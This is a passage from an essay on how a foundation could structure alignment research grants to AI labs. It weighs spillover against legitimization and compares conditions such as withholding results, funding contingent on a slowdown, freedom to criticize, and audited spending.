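For the lab team in the example, withholding is a weak rule because the lab that would most like to use the results already has them. Spillover might halve to 0.02, since rivals would learn nothing, but progress would also fall, perhaps to 0.09, because nobody outside could build on the work. The net value would drop to 0.04. The rule suits the theory group better, because if one of its theorems turned out to resemble probability theory, the group could keep it from every lab.

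### Who pays for work that nobody sees?

Withholding ideas also affects which groups survive. Kulveit's Prague group struggled for money after holding back its ideas on language models. It has had more funding in 2026 and is growing reasonably fast, but Kulveit still thinks people get almost no credit for steps they choose not to take. If funders reward only visible results, careless groups will grow while careful ones shrink, even if the funders say they value caution.

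In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Ngo replied that communities which do give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run. Others explained that this is hard because anyone can claim to have held something back. One commenter suggested that researchers publish a hash, a short code computed from the text of a withheld idea. The code doesn't reveal the idea, but if the author later publishes the text, anyone can check that it matches. Another had considered this but decided it wasn't worth it, because proving that the idea was good would have taken a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A hash also proves only that the text existed when the hash was published, so a researcher could post hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the one that came true.

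A funder has better options, such as paying trusted reviewers to read unpublished work under a confidentiality agreement, or giving groups general support for several years so that a thin list of publications doesn't end their funding. A donor who questioned MIRI in 2025 suggested that even when a project is too dangerous to describe, a group could disclose the hours spent, the type of project, whether it was still running and any later effects. The funder could also count harm, not only restraint. One commenter proposed giving negative credit for work that speeds up the race, much as a government taxes pollution. Negative credit is easier to apply than credit for restraint because published work leaves evidence, but few funders ask about harm in their grant applications.

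### Pay only if AI development slows down

A foundation could promise its $30 million to alignment research but release it only when governments agree to a slowdown. This would address both objections. As under Plan A, regulation would contain the spillover, and until governments agreed, no lab could cite the research as a reason not to slow down.

No published alignment grant seems to work this way. The closest example is Resolution's, which provides $108 million in basic funding and another $52 million that depends on how well the group hires and how much computing power it needs. So a large funder is willing to tie about a third of a grant to future events, but neither of these conditions concerns a halt.

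The obvious drawback is that the research is delayed. If there is a 10% chance of a slowdown, the lab project's 0.12 units are worth an expected 0.012, compared with 0.05 if the foundation pays now. The promise would have to raise the chance of a slowdown by about 0.4 percentage points to make up the difference. A single foundation is unlikely to manage that, though a large group of funders acting together might. Fewer trained researchers would also be ready to use the time if the slowdown came.

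The foundation could instead pay a lab that slows down on its own. Thirty million dollars is less than 2% of what Google DeepMind spent in 2024, so it would do little to persuade a leading lab to give up a release. Because OpenAI and Anthropic have broken pledges, the foundation should also pay only after the lab has slowed down. A more practical compromise is to fund research now and keep a reserve for the first year of a halt, when the field would need to grow quickly.

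### Require freedom to criticize the lab

A funder could require that the researchers it pays at a lab be free to criticize their employer in public without losing their jobs or shares. This would address the legitimization objection, since outsiders get better information from a team that can object in public than from one that can't. It would have no effect on spillover.

OpenAI's old exit contracts show why the right should be in writing, but a written right may not be enough. A commenter on Ngo's essay, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, recalled that the team checked all external communication and refused or edited any talk or article that risked an online controversy. The team wanted good publicity or none, and people who caused a controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting. The commenter still felt too cautious to say much more. This is one person's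 recollection, but a contract clause wouldn't remove that sort of pressure.

Such a clause would need exceptions for security flaws, customers' data and unreleased models, and a cautious legal department could stretch those exceptions. Other staff might tell the safety team less if they feared it would be published. The lab could also refuse the grant, and requiring the clause would then have the same result as funding only outsiders.

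Researchers outside the labs mostly have this freedom already. Suppose the rule reduces the lab team's loss from legitimization from 0.03 to 0.01. The project is then worth 0.07. If nobody uses the right, the loss stays at 0.03 and could even grow, because the lab can advertise how open it is.

### Require audited spending and computing power

Donated money can replace money the lab would have spent anyway. Suppose the lab responds to the foundation's grant by moving $15 million from its own interpretability budget to capabilities. Only half of the promised research is new, so progress is 0.06. Spillover stays at 0.04 because the extra capabilities spending makes up for the spillover the lost research would have caused, and the lab looks just as responsible as before. The project is now worth −0.01.

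An audit can prevent this. The lab would agree to keep its own spending at a stated level, and an outside accountant would check its budget and computing records. With such an audit, OpenAI's Superalignment team would have had evidence of its shortage to take to the board or the public while the team still existed.

The auditor would have to decide what counts as safety work. If the 500 or more people doing post-training count, a lab could meet almost any target without hiring anyone, so the contract would have to name the projects or exclude work that mainly improves the product. Audits also favour research whose results are easy to describe in advance. When the donor asked for a breakdown of costs, the MIRI employee said the organisation wanted freedom to try odd projects with a small chance of success, and that donors who want a specific product should give it less money. That is a fair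 defence for a small nonprofit spending donations, but a lab that has publicly promised a certain share of its computing power to safety can't use it.

A clean audit could also strengthen the legitimization effect, since a lab that has proved it spent what it promised looks more responsible than one that only says it did. For someone who wants the race to stop, a lab that truthfully reports spending 5% on alignment may be more of a problem than one that falsely claims 20%.

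### The rules side by side

| Condition | Does it address spillover? | Does it address legitimization? | Main cost | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only outsiders | Slightly, since labs can read published work | Mostly, unless a lab is the donor | Less access to new models and computing power | OpenAI's grant; Resolution |
| Avoid commercial topics | Mostly, though later uses are hard to foresee | No | Labs may never adopt the results | MIRI's logical induction |
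| Withhold risky results | Partly, but a lab can use its own results | No | Less feedback, credit and funding | MIRI since 2018; Conjecture |
| Pay only after a slowdown | Mostly | Mostly | Little research until then | None found; Resolution's $52 million is closest in form |
| Freedom to criticize | No | Partly, if staff use it | Labs may refuse or tell the team less | DeepMind's checks on communication |
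| Audited spending | Partly, by stopping labs from diverting money | Partly, though a clean audit reassures people | Disclosure and less flexibility | OpenAI's 20% pledge |

One contract can combine several of the rules. If the lab agrees that its team will study only concealment, may criticize the company and will have an audited budget, the project adds 0.10 units and loses 0.01 to spillover and 0.01 to legitimization. Its net value is then 0.08, twice the benchmark.

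That result depends heavily on the figure for legitimization, which nobody has measured. If safety work reassures governments seven times as much as the example assumes, the lab project is worth only 0.02 even with all three terms, and the benchmark does more harm than good. In that case, the foundation should fund the theory group.
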